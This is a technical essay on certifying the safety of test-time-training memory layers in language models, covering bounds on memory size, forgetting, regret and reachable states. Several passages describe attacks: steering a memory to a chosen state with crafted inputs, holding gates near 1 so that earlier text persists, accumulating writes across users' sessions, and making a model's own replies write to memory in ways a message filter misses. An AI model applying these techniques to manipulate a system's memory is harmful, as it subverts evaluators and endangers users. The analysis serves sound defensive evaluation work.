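A cleverer procedure might avoid the listing, but complexity theory suggests that no procedure is likely to be fast in every case. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether at least one text makes a given transformer return "accept", for transformers that read a text and return a verdict. The problem is undecidable in general, but it becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length or if the transformer computes with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do.

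With fixed-width numbers, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only as a power of the transformer's size. With a length limit, it is at least NP-hard. No known fast algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. These results are for transformers without fast weights, but adding a recurrent memory is unlikely to make the problem easier. Bollig's notes include a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range, even for a feed-forward network, which has no memory.

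Melo and colleagues (2025) propose making alignment decidable by building only finite systems that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking even one finite system can require an impractical amount of computation, and that no algorithm can check a safety claim across finite systems of every size. Only the first objection applies to a TTT layer with fixed-size memory, because an evaluator needs an answer about that system, not about every system it might have turned into.

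These are worst-case results. Sälzer and colleagues point out that their undecidability theorem does not rule out incomplete methods. Such a method might never approve an unsafe system, yet fail to approve some safe ones. A developer could then choose a rule that the method can handle, such as the one-number memory that always stays between −1 and 1. Fixing the rule helps in that case, because the proof remains valid for as long as the rule runs. But whether there is a proof depends on the particular rule and the property someone wants to prove.

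### Five claims that a certificate could make

Some properties are easy to prove even when the memory's future is unpredictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that prediction can become intractable even when the update rule is known perfectly. Suppose a rule doubles a number and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Two states that differ by a billionth will differ by a large fraction of the range about 30 steps later, so a tiny error in measuring the state soon ruins any forecast. Yet the state always stays between 0 and 1, because the rule drops everything before the decimal point.

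A claim about average performance can also be true of a system that sometimes fails badly, because the average hardly changes if one stream in a million makes the system dangerous. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), on software that revises the tools and instructions around a language model, defines average performance as the expected loss over tasks from a given distribution. Its stability analysis assumes that the tasks are independent and come from outside the system. Conversations often break this assumption because users respond to what the model has just written, and an attacker breaks it deliberately.

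No rule can achieve a low inner loss on every sequence without restrictions on the inputs. An adversary who knows the rule can compute what the memory will return for a key, then supply 1 or −1 as the value, whichever is further from that output. The squared error is then at least 1 at every step. Provable versions of the claim therefore restrict the inputs or compare the loss with that of some other memory. Even a memory with very low loss may be storing harmful instructions accurately. *Towards Safe World Models* makes the more general point that updates can adapt a system successfully without keeping it safe.

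A bound on the state does not by itself limit what a system can compute. Every value in Siegelmann and Sontag's universal network stays between 0 and 1 for any input, yet the network can run any program. A useful certificate must also give one bound in advance that holds for all input streams. If the bound may depend on the stream and the step, almost any rule has one, because a finite number of ordinary updates produces finite numbers.

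In the table, Wₜ is the memory state after step t, ℓ is the inner loss, and ε and B are limits that the evaluator states in advance.

| Claim | Quantifiers | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The code is unchanged | None over inputs: the code, slow weights and settings in use are the ones that the evaluator examined | Anything that the original rule allows |
| The rule does well on average over a task distribution | On average over input streams from a stated distribution, the task loss is at most ε | Serious failures on rare streams or on streams from elsewhere |
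| The inner loss is low on every sequence | For every permitted stream and every step t, ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ) is at most ε | Accurate storage of harmful content |
| The state stays bounded | There is one B such that, for every permitted stream and every step t, the size of Wₜ is at most B | Unsafe behaviour from a state within the bound |
| Behaviour is safe in every reachable state | For every permitted stream, every step t and every next query, the system's output is outside a stated forbidden set | Harm from inputs that were not permitted, or from outputs missing from the forbidden set |

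## What can be proved about the rule for every input

For a simple update rule, a short calculation can prove limits that hold for every possible text on how large the memory grows, how long it keeps traces of an earlier state, and how much worse it recalls than a fixed memory would have. Some learned rules are too complicated to analyse by hand, but statisticians can still bound how often they fail on tasks like the ones in their training.

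### How large the memory can grow

The delta rule changes a memory s to s − b(s·k − v)k. Take b = 1, so that each write makes the memory return exactly v for the key k. Suppose also that every key has length 1 and every value lies between −1 and 1. The update then replaces the part of s that points along k and leaves the part at right angles to k alone. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖new s‖² = ‖s‖² − (s·k)² + v²

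The squared size rises by at most 1 per step, so a memory that starts empty has size at most √t after t steps.

An adversary who knows the rule can reach this limit by always choosing a value of 1 and a key at right angles to the current memory, so that the write erases nothing. The key (1, 0) gives s = (1, 0). The key (0, 1) then gives (1, 1), which has size √2. A key pointing along (1, −1) then gives about (1.71, 0.29), which has size √3. After 10,000 steps the size is 100. Weaker writing slows the growth but doesn't stop it. With b = 0.5, the adversary can still reach about 58 in the same number of steps.

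A forgetting factor a gives a limit that holds for texts of any length. The update becomes

s becomes a(s − (s·k)k) + vk

and the new squared size is at most a²‖s‖² + 1. If the old squared size is no more than 1/(1 − a²), the new one isn't either, because a²/(1 − a²) + 1 equals 1/(1 − a²). By induction, a memory that starts empty never exceeds 1/√(1 − a²), which is 7.09 for a = 0.99. The same limit holds for any writing strength between 0 and 1.

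The delta rule's correction makes this limit much lower than forgetting alone would. *HorizonStream* (2026), on reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from video, gives a bound for a gated memory that adds each write without first erasing the old answer. That bound is 1/(1 − a), which is 100 with the same numbers, and an adversary can approach it by repeatedly writing the same pair. Without the gate, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. In an experiment in *Variational Linear Attention* (2026), a purely additive memory reached a size of about 1,600 after 1,000 steps, while the paper's own error-correcting memory stayed below 15.

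That paper also claims that its memory levels off whenever the inputs are bounded, but its proof shows only that the memory's size is at most its starting size plus the sum of all recall errors so far. This sum can grow forever if the errors continue. In the right-angle example every error is 1, so a bound of this form would be 10,000 after 10,000 steps. The measured plateau is evidence only about the inputs in the experiment.

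For typical inputs, the memory stays small even under the delta rule without forgetting. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) derives a bound of 2E‖v‖²/λ on the memory's average squared size when inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Here E‖v‖² is the average squared size of the values, and λ measures how much the keys cover the direction they cover least. If the keys point in every direction of a plane equally often, λ is 1/2, and values of size 1 give an average squared size of at most 4. The adversary's inputs give the memory a squared size of 10,000 after 10,000 steps. An evaluator who measured the memory on ordinary text would see no sign of this growth.

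### The conditions behind the bound

The calculation depends on the length of the keys. If a key has length 2 and b = 1, the update multiplies the part of the memory along the key by 1 − 4 = −3 before writing, so the memory can grow where it should shrink. The layers in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* use keys whose squared length is close to their number of components, so it would be about 128 in a head the size of Kimi K3's. The design compensates by dividing the step size by this squared length.

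The proof also needs a limit on the size of the values. If the layer normalises its input vectors, an evaluator can compute the largest possible size from the projection matrix, and the bound on the memory rises in proportion to that size. This part of the proof depends on the slow weights only through this number, so the evaluator does not need to know what the layer has learned to store.

Forgetting is harder to guarantee because in most designs the gate depends on the input, so the bound must use the largest retention, a, that any input can produce. The bound rises from 7.09 at a = 0.99 to 22.4 at 0.999 and 70.7 at 0.9999, and at a = 1 there is no fixed bound. *HorizonStream* states that the largest gate value over all steps must be below 1, which rules out a gate that can come arbitrarily close to 1. Rounding can also remove the bound, since a retention of 0.999 becomes exactly 1 in bfloat16,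 a common 16-bit number format. A developer who wants the certificate can cap the gate below 1.

None of this carries over directly to a memory with several layers, because the correction no longer acts along one key. A cruder bound still holds if the software caps each gradient step at size c. If the layer keeps a fraction a of its memory at each step, a memory that starts empty cannot grow larger than c/(1 − a). Without forgetting, the memory can move by at most c per step. TTT-E2E takes one step for about every 1,000 tokens, so with such a cap its fast weights could move by at most about 128c over a text of 128,000 tokens. That bound may be enough if the memory is reset between texts and their length is limited.

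### A small change that removes the bound

Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 successor to Gated DeltaNet, is designed to give the layer finer control by letting it set separately how strongly to erase each component of the memory. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* that this also allows the memory to grow without limit.

The ordinary delta rule looks up the old answer with the key k and removes it along k. The newer rule looks it up with a reweighted key but still removes it along k. For example, if k = (1, 1)/√2, the erase weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the memory is s = (1, −1), then the memory returns 0 for k and there is nothing to erase. But the reweighted key returns 0.8/√2, and the layer subtracts that amount along k. This leaves (0.6, −1.4), so the memory's norm rises from 1.41 to 1.52 even though nothing was written.

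Zhang and colleagues give the exact maximum growth in one erasure. Let μ be the part of the reweighted key that points along k, and γ the part at right angles to k. The largest factor by which an erasure can enlarge the memory is

½(√(μ² + γ²) + √((2 − μ)² + γ²))

In the example, μ is 0.5 and γ is 0.4, so the factor is about 1.10. The factor equals 1 only when γ is zero, as it always is in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. Zhang and colleagues then construct a sequence that alternates two permitted updates, each of which enlarges the direction the other has just enlarged. After a single write, the memory grows exponentially even though nothing more is written to it.

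This also happened in training on texts of 64,000 tokens. Three of eight pre-training runs broke down numerically, as did four of eight runs that introduced the new rule only later in training. In one failed run, the memory overflowed at token 52,736. When the researchers replayed the same text with all writing switched off after the first 64 tokens, the memory still grew, while the memories of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention shrank. Another run finished with an ordinary training loss although one entry of its memory had reached about 3 × 10³⁶, so monitoring the loss would not have revealed the problem.

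The repair divides the erase weights equally between looking up and removing, so that both use the same direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that this restores a bound on the rule's memory, which then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the text's length. In their 1.6-billion-parameter models, the repaired version scored 6.8 points higher than the original at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts. A certificate for one version of the layer would not have applied to the other, even though the two formulas look much alike.

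The published formula for Kimi Delta Attention, the layer in K3, allows each component's retention factor to be as high as 1. The limit that can be proved from the formula alone therefore grows with the square root of the input length. Proving a fixed limit requires evidence that the retention factors in the released model stay below a fixed number less than 1.

### How quickly the memory forgets an earlier state

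Suppose two copies of a layer have read different texts and now hold the memories s and s′. Both then read the same inputs. Each update adds the same term vk to both memories, so it cancels in their difference d, which changes only by

d becomes a(d − (d·k)k)

Removing the part along k cannot make d longer, so each step multiplies the length of d by at most a. After n steps, this difference is at most aⁿ times as long as it was at the start, a property called contraction. With a = 0.99, the difference shrinks at least a thousandfold in 688 steps.

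Combined with the size bound, this lets an evaluator ignore old history. Two memories of size at most 7.09 differ by at most 14.2, and after 688 shared inputs they differ by at most 0.0142. The last 688 inputs therefore determine the memory almost completely. This would be particularly useful for persistent memory, where the old history can span years of sessions.

Contraction replaces an unlimited set of histories with a finite set of recent ones, but that set is still too large to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10³²³³ sequences of 688 tokens.

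A drawback of the guarantee is that it applies to useful memories as well as harmful ones. In the contract from the first section, about 19,000 tokens might separate the definition of "Supplier" on page 2 from its use on page 40. At a constant retention of 0.99, the trace of the definition would shrink by a factor of about 10⁸³. A layer that has to remember information over such distances must sometimes keep its gate much closer to 1, and whether to allow that is a design choice.

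*A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives the general form of this result for recurrent networks. If every transition multiplies the difference between two states by at most ρ, where ρ < 1, the influence of the starting state after t steps is at most ρᵗ. A second formula bounds the influence of a single earlier input, which fades at the same rate, but it assumes that an input only adds to the state. In a TTT layer, an input also sets the key and the gate, so it changes what happens to everything already in memory. The proof for the starting state carries over to the delta rule, but the effect of changing one input needs a separate calculation.

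### Gates, stacked layers and generated text

An input that pushes the gate towards 1 weakens the guarantee. At a retention of 0.9999, the difference between two memories takes about 69,000 steps to shrink a thousandfold. At exactly 1, this difference never grows, but it may never shrink. For example, if all later keys are (1, 0), a difference in the second component remains forever. An attacker who finds text that keeps the gate near 1 can therefore make earlier text affect the memory for much longer than an evaluator measured on ordinary documents.

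The proof also assumes that both copies of the layer receive the same vectors. In a stack of layers, giving both copies the same tokens does not ensure this. If the lower memories differ, the layers above them compute different keys and gates in the two copies, and the write terms no longer cancel. The lower memories may converge first and the upper ones follow, but proving this would require a limit on how strongly each layer responds to small changes in its input. K3's ordinary attention layers make convergence harder to prove because they keep a record of the whole text, so the effect of a difference in the opening words can persist indefinitely.

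For a memory with several layers, the distance between weights may be the wrong thing to measure. For example, a memory with two weights, w₁ and w₂, might return the product w₁w₂ for the key 1. If two copies start from (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) and are trained in small steps to return the value 1, their weights move apart, towards (1, 1) and (−1, −1), although both copies always give the same output. A useful proof would have to compare their outputs instead.

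Generated text breaks the assumption of shared inputs altogether. A language model reads its own output as its next input, and that output depends on its memory. Consider a memory of one number that changes by

s becomes 0.99s + 0.01v

If two such memories receive the same series of values v, the difference between them shrinks by 1% per step. Now suppose the system chooses v itself, setting it to 1 when s is at least zero and to −1 otherwise. If one copy starts at 0.001 and the other at −0.001, the first moves towards 1 and the second towards −1. The difference between them grows from 0.002 to almost 2, even though the update rule is still contractive for any given series of values.

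Random sampling can separate two copies in the same way, since a slight difference in probabilities sometimes changes which word the model picks. The mathematical statement remains true if the model's own words count as inputs. But an early instruction could still matter after 688 tokens, because the model might repeat it in its own text every few hundred tokens, writing it into memory again each time.

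### Recall compared with the best fixed memory

No rule can recall every value correctly on every sequence, but a proof can compare its errors with those of another memory. Regret is the total inner loss of the changing memory minus the total loss of the best fixed memory, chosen with knowledge of the whole sequence:

regret = Σ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁) − min over U of Σ ℓₜ(U)

Here ℓₜ is the inner loss on the input at step t, and U ranges over a stated set of fixed memories.

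This comparison suits TTT layers because many of them perform online gradient descent, taking a gradient step on each new example. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) explains that the delta rule takes such a step from the previous memory, whereas plain linear attention corresponds to a single step from an empty memory on all past examples at once. *MesaNet* (2025) derives the update rules of several other layers from online learning objectives.

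Martin Zinkevich proved in 2003 that online gradient descent has low regret on every sequence, under certain conditions. In its common form, the bound is

regret ≤ DG√T

where T is the number of steps, D is the largest distance between two memories in the permitted set, and G is the largest possible size of a gradient. With D = 2, G = 1 and T = 10,000, the total excess loss is at most 200, or 0.02 per step on average.

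The proof follows the distance from the current memory W to any fixed memory U. A gradient step of size η changes the squared distance to at most

‖W − U‖² − 2ηg·(W − U) + η²G²

where g is the gradient. If the loss is convex, which means that its graph never lies below its tangents, the excess loss ℓ(W) − ℓ(U) is at most g·(W − U). Whenever W does worse than U, the step therefore also moves W closer to U, apart from a small error. The squared distance is at most D² to begin with and cannot become negative, so the total excess is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. Choosing η = D/(G√T) makes this equal to DG√T.

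Each condition can fail in a TTT layer. Squared error is convex in the weights of a single matrix, but generally not in the weights of a multi-layer memory, so the theorem does not cover TTT-MLP, Titans or TTT-E2E. The memory must also stay within a bounded set. The theorem assumes a projection step, which moves any memory that leaves the set back to the nearest point in it. The standard delta rule has no such step. The size of the gradient must also have a limit, G. If the memory and the values both have size at most 1, the error can be as large as 2. For half the squared error, G is then 2 and the average excess is at most 0.04.

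Even when all these conditions hold, the bound depends on the step size. The example with G = 1 requires η = 0.02, but a trained gate sets its own writing strength for each token. At a constant strength of 0.5, the same calculation only guarantees an average excess of at most about 0.25.

The delta rule has a stronger guarantee when b = 1, every key has length 1, and some fixed memory U gives the correct value for every key in the stream. Each update then reduces the squared distance from s to U by exactly the squared error at that step. If the memory starts empty, the squared errors add up to at most ‖U‖², however long the stream is. For example, if ‖U‖ = 1, the layer can make at most 100 errors of size 0.1 or above.

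For texts without such a U, a rule may have low regret and still give inaccurate answers. In the right-angle example, suppose the adversary always turns the key in the same direction. Over 10,000 steps the keys go round the plane about 31 times, so no fixed memory answers them much better than an empty one. The delta rule's regret is close to zero, but its answer is wrong by 1 every time a new pair arrives.

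*Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* proves that a suitably sized step always reduces the loss on the current example, but warns that the cumulative loss might not fall. In the two-token example with b = 0.5, the update for token B halves the error on B but moves the answer for A from 0.5 to 0.41, further from its value of 1.

Stronger assumptions about the inputs give much smaller regret. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies idealised predictors on random regression data. Regret grows as log T for a predictor that adjusts only for the number of examples, but stays below a constant for one that also adjusts to the examples themselves. The paper constructs attention and state-space networks that make these predictions, but this does not show that ordinary training would find them. All these guarantees concern the inner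 loss, and they do not establish that a low inner loss means good behaviour.

### Statistical guarantees for learned rules

A learned optimiser is closely related to a TTT update rule. It is a program, often a neural network, that proposes each step in solving a mathematical problem. Developers train it on many example problems, then fix its weights and apply it to new ones. Its steps may not follow a formula that anyone can analyse by hand, so mathematicians instead ask how often it will succeed on problems from the same source as the training examples.

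PAC-Bayes bounds relate a rule's average loss on unseen problems to its average loss on the training problems. The difference they allow shrinks as the number of training problems grows. It also depends on how far training has moved the rule from the prior, a distribution over rules that the researchers choose independently of the data in the bound. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Sucker, Fadili and Ochs, 2024) contrasts this approach with worst-case analysis, which must also cover strange problems that never occur in practice.

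Sucker and Ochs (2024), in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, use such a bound to estimate how often a learned optimiser converges. Nobody can observe convergence directly, because it concerns infinitely many steps. Instead they check three conditions which together imply it for a broad class of problems: the loss falls enough at each step, the gradient stays in proportion to the step just taken, and the iterates remain bounded. They count how often these conditions fail in N training problems. When N is large, and for a suitable constant λ, the bound is approximately

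true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + (KL + ln(1/ε))/λ

KL measures how far the trained rule is from the prior, and ε is the chance that the training problems were unrepresentative enough to make the bound false.

Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 1,000 candidate rules and training selects one of them. The KL term is then ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the selected rule fails on 5% of 10,000 training problems, the exact version of the bound, with λ = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, limits the true failure rate to about 6.4%. Sucker and Ochs note that the KL term can dominate such bounds. That is a serious difficulty for rules with billions of learned numbers, because training can move them very far from any prior.

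Their experiments used much smaller rules. One learned optimiser solved quadratic problems with 200 variables, and the bound guaranteed convergence on about 75% of the test problems. Another trained a neural network with 351 parameters, and the guarantee covered about 92%. Both figures depend on an approximation, because the researchers could check the conditions for only a few hundred steps. They also say that training an optimiser to meet the conditions on most problems is difficult and slow.

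According to Sucker and Ochs, the method also applies to other sequential models whose next state depends on the current one. For a TTT layer, each document could count as one problem, and the property could be that the memory stays below a certain size throughout the document. *A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms* (Ochs and Sucker, 2024) includes contraction factors among the quantities such bounds can cover. An evaluator could thus bound the share of ordinary documents on which the gates fail to provide a given rate of forgetting. The guarantee would not cover documents an attacker has chosen.

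In *Learning to Infer*, Li and Yang (2026) prove more about a different kind of learned rule. Their network takes a data set and estimates the unknown quantities behind it, such as the coefficients of a regression. It starts from a rough estimate and corrects it repeatedly, using the same fixed weights each time. Unlike a TTT layer, it averages over all observations at each correction, so their order makes no difference.

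The training tasks are simulated, each with a chosen true answer and data generated from it. One theorem shows that some network of this form comes close to the standard maximum likelihood estimate, the value under which the observed data are most probable. This result holds uniformly over a range of true values. A second theorem covers the network that training produces, but its guarantee is only an average over the simulated tasks. Its bound has separate terms for the limited number of tasks, the limited size of the network, the difference between the training target and the standard estimate, and the failure of training to find the best weights.

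Li and Yang point out that a small average error still allows large errors on rare tasks. For example, the average squared error can be 0.001 even if a type of task that makes up 1% of the distribution has a squared error of 0.1. The theorems for trained networks also assume that the new data come from the kind of model that generated the simulated tasks. Li and Yang study data that fit none of the candidate models, but those results apply to the network they construct for the proof, not to the trained one.

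A statistician can often write a plausible model of an experiment and simulate it as many times as the theorem requires, but nobody has such a model of everything people will type into a chatbot. Developers can sample past conversations instead, though these took place with other systems and before anyone had reason to attack this one.

### Stability proofs that failed in adaptive control

Engineers have certified fixed learning rules before. An adaptive controller steers a machine, such as an aircraft, while adjusting its own settings to the machine's behaviour. The adaptation law that changes the settings stays fixed. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that the whole system would remain stable under several such laws.

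*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that the proofs depended on an assumption that no physical machine satisfies. The designer had to know an upper limit on the complexity of the machine's equations and their relative degree, a number that determines how the machine responds to very fast signals. Real machines have small, fast vibrations and delays that engineers leave out of their models, so the true relative degree is unknown. Disturbances such as electrical hum also reach every real system.

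The failure begins with the controller's learning law, which in its simplest form changes a setting at a rate equal to the current error times a measured signal. Suppose the error is 0.1 sin ωt and the signal contains sin ωt. Their product averages 0.05 because the two rise and fall together. The setting drifts by 0.05 per second and has moved by 50 after 1,000 seconds, although the error never exceeded 0.1. Rohrs and colleagues call this an infinite-gain operator because an input of limited size produces an output that grows without limit.

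In the systems covered by the proofs, errors of this kind die out before the drift in the controller's settings does any harm. With unmodelled dynamics, a command that oscillates at certain frequencies can leave an error that never disappears. A persistent disturbance of any frequency, even a constant one, can do the same. As the settings drift, the controller reacts more and more strongly, until it excites the fast vibrations that the model left out and the system becomes unstable. The theorems were correct, but no real system met their assumptions, and Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the published algorithms with confidence in practical designs.

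One proposed remedy was to vary the commands enough to keep the controller learning about the whole system. This can make the idealised system exponentially stable, which means that deviations shrink at a steady rate and the system can tolerate some modelling error. Rohrs and colleagues caution that the tolerable error may be extremely small and that the commands must be rich in low frequencies in particular.

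For a TTT layer, the counterpart of the machine is everything that responds to the layer's output, including the other layers, the sampled text and the user. The size bound holds however these respond, because its proof allows any sequence of keys and values within the stated limits. This makes it more robust than the old stability theorems. The contraction proof also allows any inputs, but only if both copies receive the same ones, which feedback prevents. A regret bound for every sequence remains true under feedback, but the comparison with a fixed memory loses some of its meaning, because a different fixed memory would have produced different replies and the user would then have written something else. Statistical guarantees are the most vulnerable, because the system's own behaviour can change the distribution they depend on.

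Control engineers responded to the counterexample by changing the adaptation laws. Projection returns the settings to a prescribed range whenever they leave it. Leakage makes the settings decay towards a default value. With a leakage rate of 0.01 per second, a setting under a constant drift of 0.05 would level off at 5 instead of drifting forever. A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small enough to be noise.

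Projection, leakage and the dead zone all have close counterparts in TTT layers. Software can clip the fast weights to a fixed range, a forgetting gate is a form of leakage, and a layer could skip any write whose recall error is below a threshold. But each repair has a condition or a drawback. Projection works only if the range contains settings that control the machine well, leakage pulls even correct settings away from their values, and a dead zone requires a limit on the disturbance. Nguyen, of NASA's Ames Research Center, tested a later modification on the Rohrs counterexample. The strength of its correction also has a limit, which depends on the kind of uncertainty in the machine.

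## Which memory states inputs can produce

Limiting the memory's size still leaves a vast number of possible states. A certificate has to cover only the reachable ones, those that some permitted input stream can produce. Evaluators could test all of these if there were only a few thousand, but the memory exists to record what the system reads, so a layer that does this well gives whoever writes the text a lot of control over its state.

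### Steering the memory to a chosen state

Under the delta rule with b = 1 and no forgetting, someone who can choose the keys and values freely can change an empty memory to (0.3, −0.8) in two writes. The first write uses the key (1, 0) and the value 0.3, which changes the memory to (0.3, 0). The second uses the key (0, 1) and the value −0.8. The memory returns 0 for this key, so the update adds −0.8 times the key and gives (0.3, −0.8).

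The starting state doesn't affect the final state. From (−0.6, 0.2), the same two writes give (0.3, 0.2) and then (0.3, −0.8). If keys have d components, d writes with keys at right angles to one another can set the memory to any target. In a 64-by-64 matrix memory, each write stores 64 numbers, so 64 writes can set all 4,096 entries.

Steering also works with overlapping keys, but the values must account for the overlap. Starting from an empty memory, the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) with values 0.9 and −0.46 again produce (0.3, −0.8). The first write gives (0.9, 0). The memory then returns 0.54 for the second key, which is 1 too high, so the update subtracts the whole key. Forgetting requires only a small correction. If the memory keeps 99% of its contents at each step and the keys are at right angles, raising the first value to 0.303 makes up for the loss.

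Any useful memory gives this kind of control, whatever its update rule. Suppose a memory can store any digit from 0 to 9 under each of 64 keys and later return all of them correctly. There are 10⁶⁴ ways to choose the digits, and each must leave a different state, because identical states would give identical answers. The memory therefore has at least 10⁶⁴ reachable states, and whoever chooses the digits determines which one it ends up in. A developer can reduce the number of reachable states below 10⁶⁴ only by reducing what the memory can store.

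In trained layers, a single write moves the memory much less than it does with b = 1. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) measured the step size times the squared length of the key, which corresponds to b in the delta rule. In two released TTT-Linear models, the median for each layer was between about 0.001 and 0.04. With b = 0.01 and values no larger than 1, moving an empty memory to (0.3, −0.8) takes 36 writes with the first key and about 160 with the second, a total of only about 200 tokens, or one long paragraph. Hu shows that the number of writes needed to replace an old value grows roughly as 1/b. These counts are for the plain delta rule. TTT-Linear normalises its prediction before measuring the error and updates in chunks, so its real counts could be quite different.

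An attacker who can produce only roughly the right keys would also steer the memory less precisely. Hu simulated a memory with 128-component keys and b = 1, and stored an old value, then a new one, under noisy copies of the same key. The score measured how much more closely the memory's output resembled the new value than the old one, where 1 means that only the new value remained. It was 0.999 with exact copies, 0.738 with noise of 0.05 in each component, and 0.128 with noise of 0.20.

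### Counting the states

A 64-by-64 memory with 16 bits per number holds 65,536 bits, so it has 2^65,536 possible settings, a number with 19,729 digits. This memory size is realistic. The models in *DeltaTTT* (2026) have 24 layers and use 16 memory heads of this width, with keys of length 1.

A short session can reach far fewer of these settings. The starting state and the rule are fixed, so each text produces exactly one state, and there cannot be more reachable states than texts. The vocabulary in *DeltaTTT* has 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, so each token supplies 17 bits. A text of 1,000 tokens supplies 17,000 bits, and texts of that length can produce only a tiny fraction of the settings of a single head. Producing all of that head's settings would require texts of at least 3,856 tokens. The 16 heads of one layer hold about 1.05 million bits, while a text of 32,768 tokens, the length used in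 training, supplies about 557,000. Even texts of that length therefore cannot produce most settings of the memory, but there are still far too many such texts to test.

Many memory settings also make little difference to the output. When Hu stopped all updates in the two TTT-Linear models, perplexity on *War and Peace* rose by factors of 4.2 and 4.5, so those models depend heavily on their memory. But *Anchor* (2026) found that in one trained TTT model, a few layers near the two ends of the stack accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Switching off updates in those layers raised perplexity from 10.19 to 488. Switching them off in the 26 layers between left it at 10.01 and reduced the memory from 201.3 to 37.7 megabytes, which is still about 300 million bits. An evaluator can't safely ignore the inner layers on this evidence, because the test used ordinary text and some other text might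 make them matter.

*Modular TTT* (2026) shows that two memories with more than one layer can give the same answers to every query and then give different answers after the same update. In the earlier example of a memory that returns the product of its two weights, the weights (1, 0.3) and (3, 0.1) both give 0.3 for the key 1, and they also match on every other key. After one gradient step of size 0.1 towards the value 1, the first memory returns 0.38 and the second 0.93. Treating memories with the same answers as one state would help evaluators, but they have to check that the memories also respond alike to later inputs.

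### What the fixed projections allow

To steer the memory to any target state, an attacker must be able to choose keys and values freely. But the attacker can choose only tokens, and the fixed projections may not map any tokens to the keys and values needed.

The two tokens from the earlier example show how restrictive this can be. A has key (1, 0) and value 1, and B has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 0. Suppose b = 1, the memory starts empty, and the text can be any sequence of A and B. An A gives (1, 0), a B after it gives (0.64, −0.48), and another A gives (1, −0.48). Repeating the same token changes nothing, and alternating the two brings the memory ever closer to (1, −0.75), where both answers are correct. These texts can therefore produce only a single series of points. The nearest of them is about 0.47 from (0.3, −0.8), which two freely chosen writes would reach exactly.

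In a real network, the first layer's input often depends only on the current token, so one can list all its possible writes by going through the vocabulary. Higher layers have many more possible writes because their inputs also depend on earlier text. The set of reachable states is thus smaller than the set of possible settings, but it can't be determined from the update formula alone. Finding it would require running the whole network on every permitted text.

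*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves a stronger result for networks that accept arbitrary vectors as input. Except for a set of weights with probability zero, a layer of Retention, a form of linear attention, can produce any sequence of output vectors given the right input vectors. The proof chooses the inputs one at a time, each to give the required output after the inputs already chosen. Any limit on such a layer's outputs must therefore come from restrictions on its inputs rather than from its equations. The theorem concerns outputs rather than memory states, and it does not show that any text contains the necessary vectors.

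Images offer finer control over the memory state than text does. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 supplies 17 bits, while a 16-by-16 patch of an ordinary colour image supplies 6,144. A model that reads images may therefore have many more reachable states than a text model with the same memory.

How the memories are arranged also affects how much an evaluator can analyse separately. In an ordinary stack, information only moves up through the layers while the system reads a given text. A higher layer's memory therefore cannot affect a lower one, and an evaluator could study the lowest memory on its own. *Universal Test-Time Training* proposes a memory shared by all layers, so a low layer can read what a high layer wrote in the previous chunk. This improves retrieval, but an evaluator would have to analyse the layers together.

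### How the reachable set grows in use

If memory resets after every session and sessions have a maximum length, the set of reachable memory states does not change after release. Raising the maximum length enlarges the set, because each additional token multiplies the number of possible texts by the vocabulary size.

When memory persists across sessions, session length no longer limits how far inputs can change it. Suppose the writing strength is 0.01, values cannot exceed 1, and a session allows at most 20 writes under a certain key. If memory resets between sessions, the answer for that key can rise from 0 to at most 0.18. If memory persists, ten such sessions can raise it to 0.87. In a system with shared memory, ten different users could supply those sessions without any of them doing anything unusual. An evaluator who tested every possible session on its own would never see this state.

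The model's own replies add further possible trajectories. If a reply has 100 words and the model could plausibly choose between two at each point, there are about 10³⁰ possible replies, and each may leave a different memory state. Even if an evaluator tries the same prompt ten times, almost all of these remain untested.

The model's replies can also write to memory, so a short message can cause many writes. A one-line request to repeat a phrase 200 times could produce about as many writes as the plain delta rule needed to reach (0.3, −0.8) with b = 0.01. A filter that checked only the user's message would miss them. The "permitted input stream" in a certificate therefore has to include the model's own text, as well as any web pages or files the system reads, which may be written by people unknown to both the user and the developer.

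### The unexplored states hypothesis

A network may work badly in states it never encountered in training, even if ordinary text produces them. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied this in Mamba-2 and several similar designs. These have a fixed update rule and a memory that starts each text at zero, but most do not correct old answers as the delta rule does. The paper's unexplored states hypothesis is that such models fail on long texts because training exposed them to only some of the states that long texts produce.

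The official Mamba-2 models were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. In the 130-million-parameter version, the standard deviation of the memory's numbers almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192, and certain layers and heads caused most of the change. The Mamba-2 models' perplexity also rose on texts much longer than those in training. In models trained from scratch, longer training texts reduced or removed the failure. More training on short texts made it worse. An 85-million-parameter model trained on 1,024-token texts began to fail on longer ones only after training on more than 7.5 times the text usually recommended for its size. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that the model had overfitted to the states that occur early in a text.

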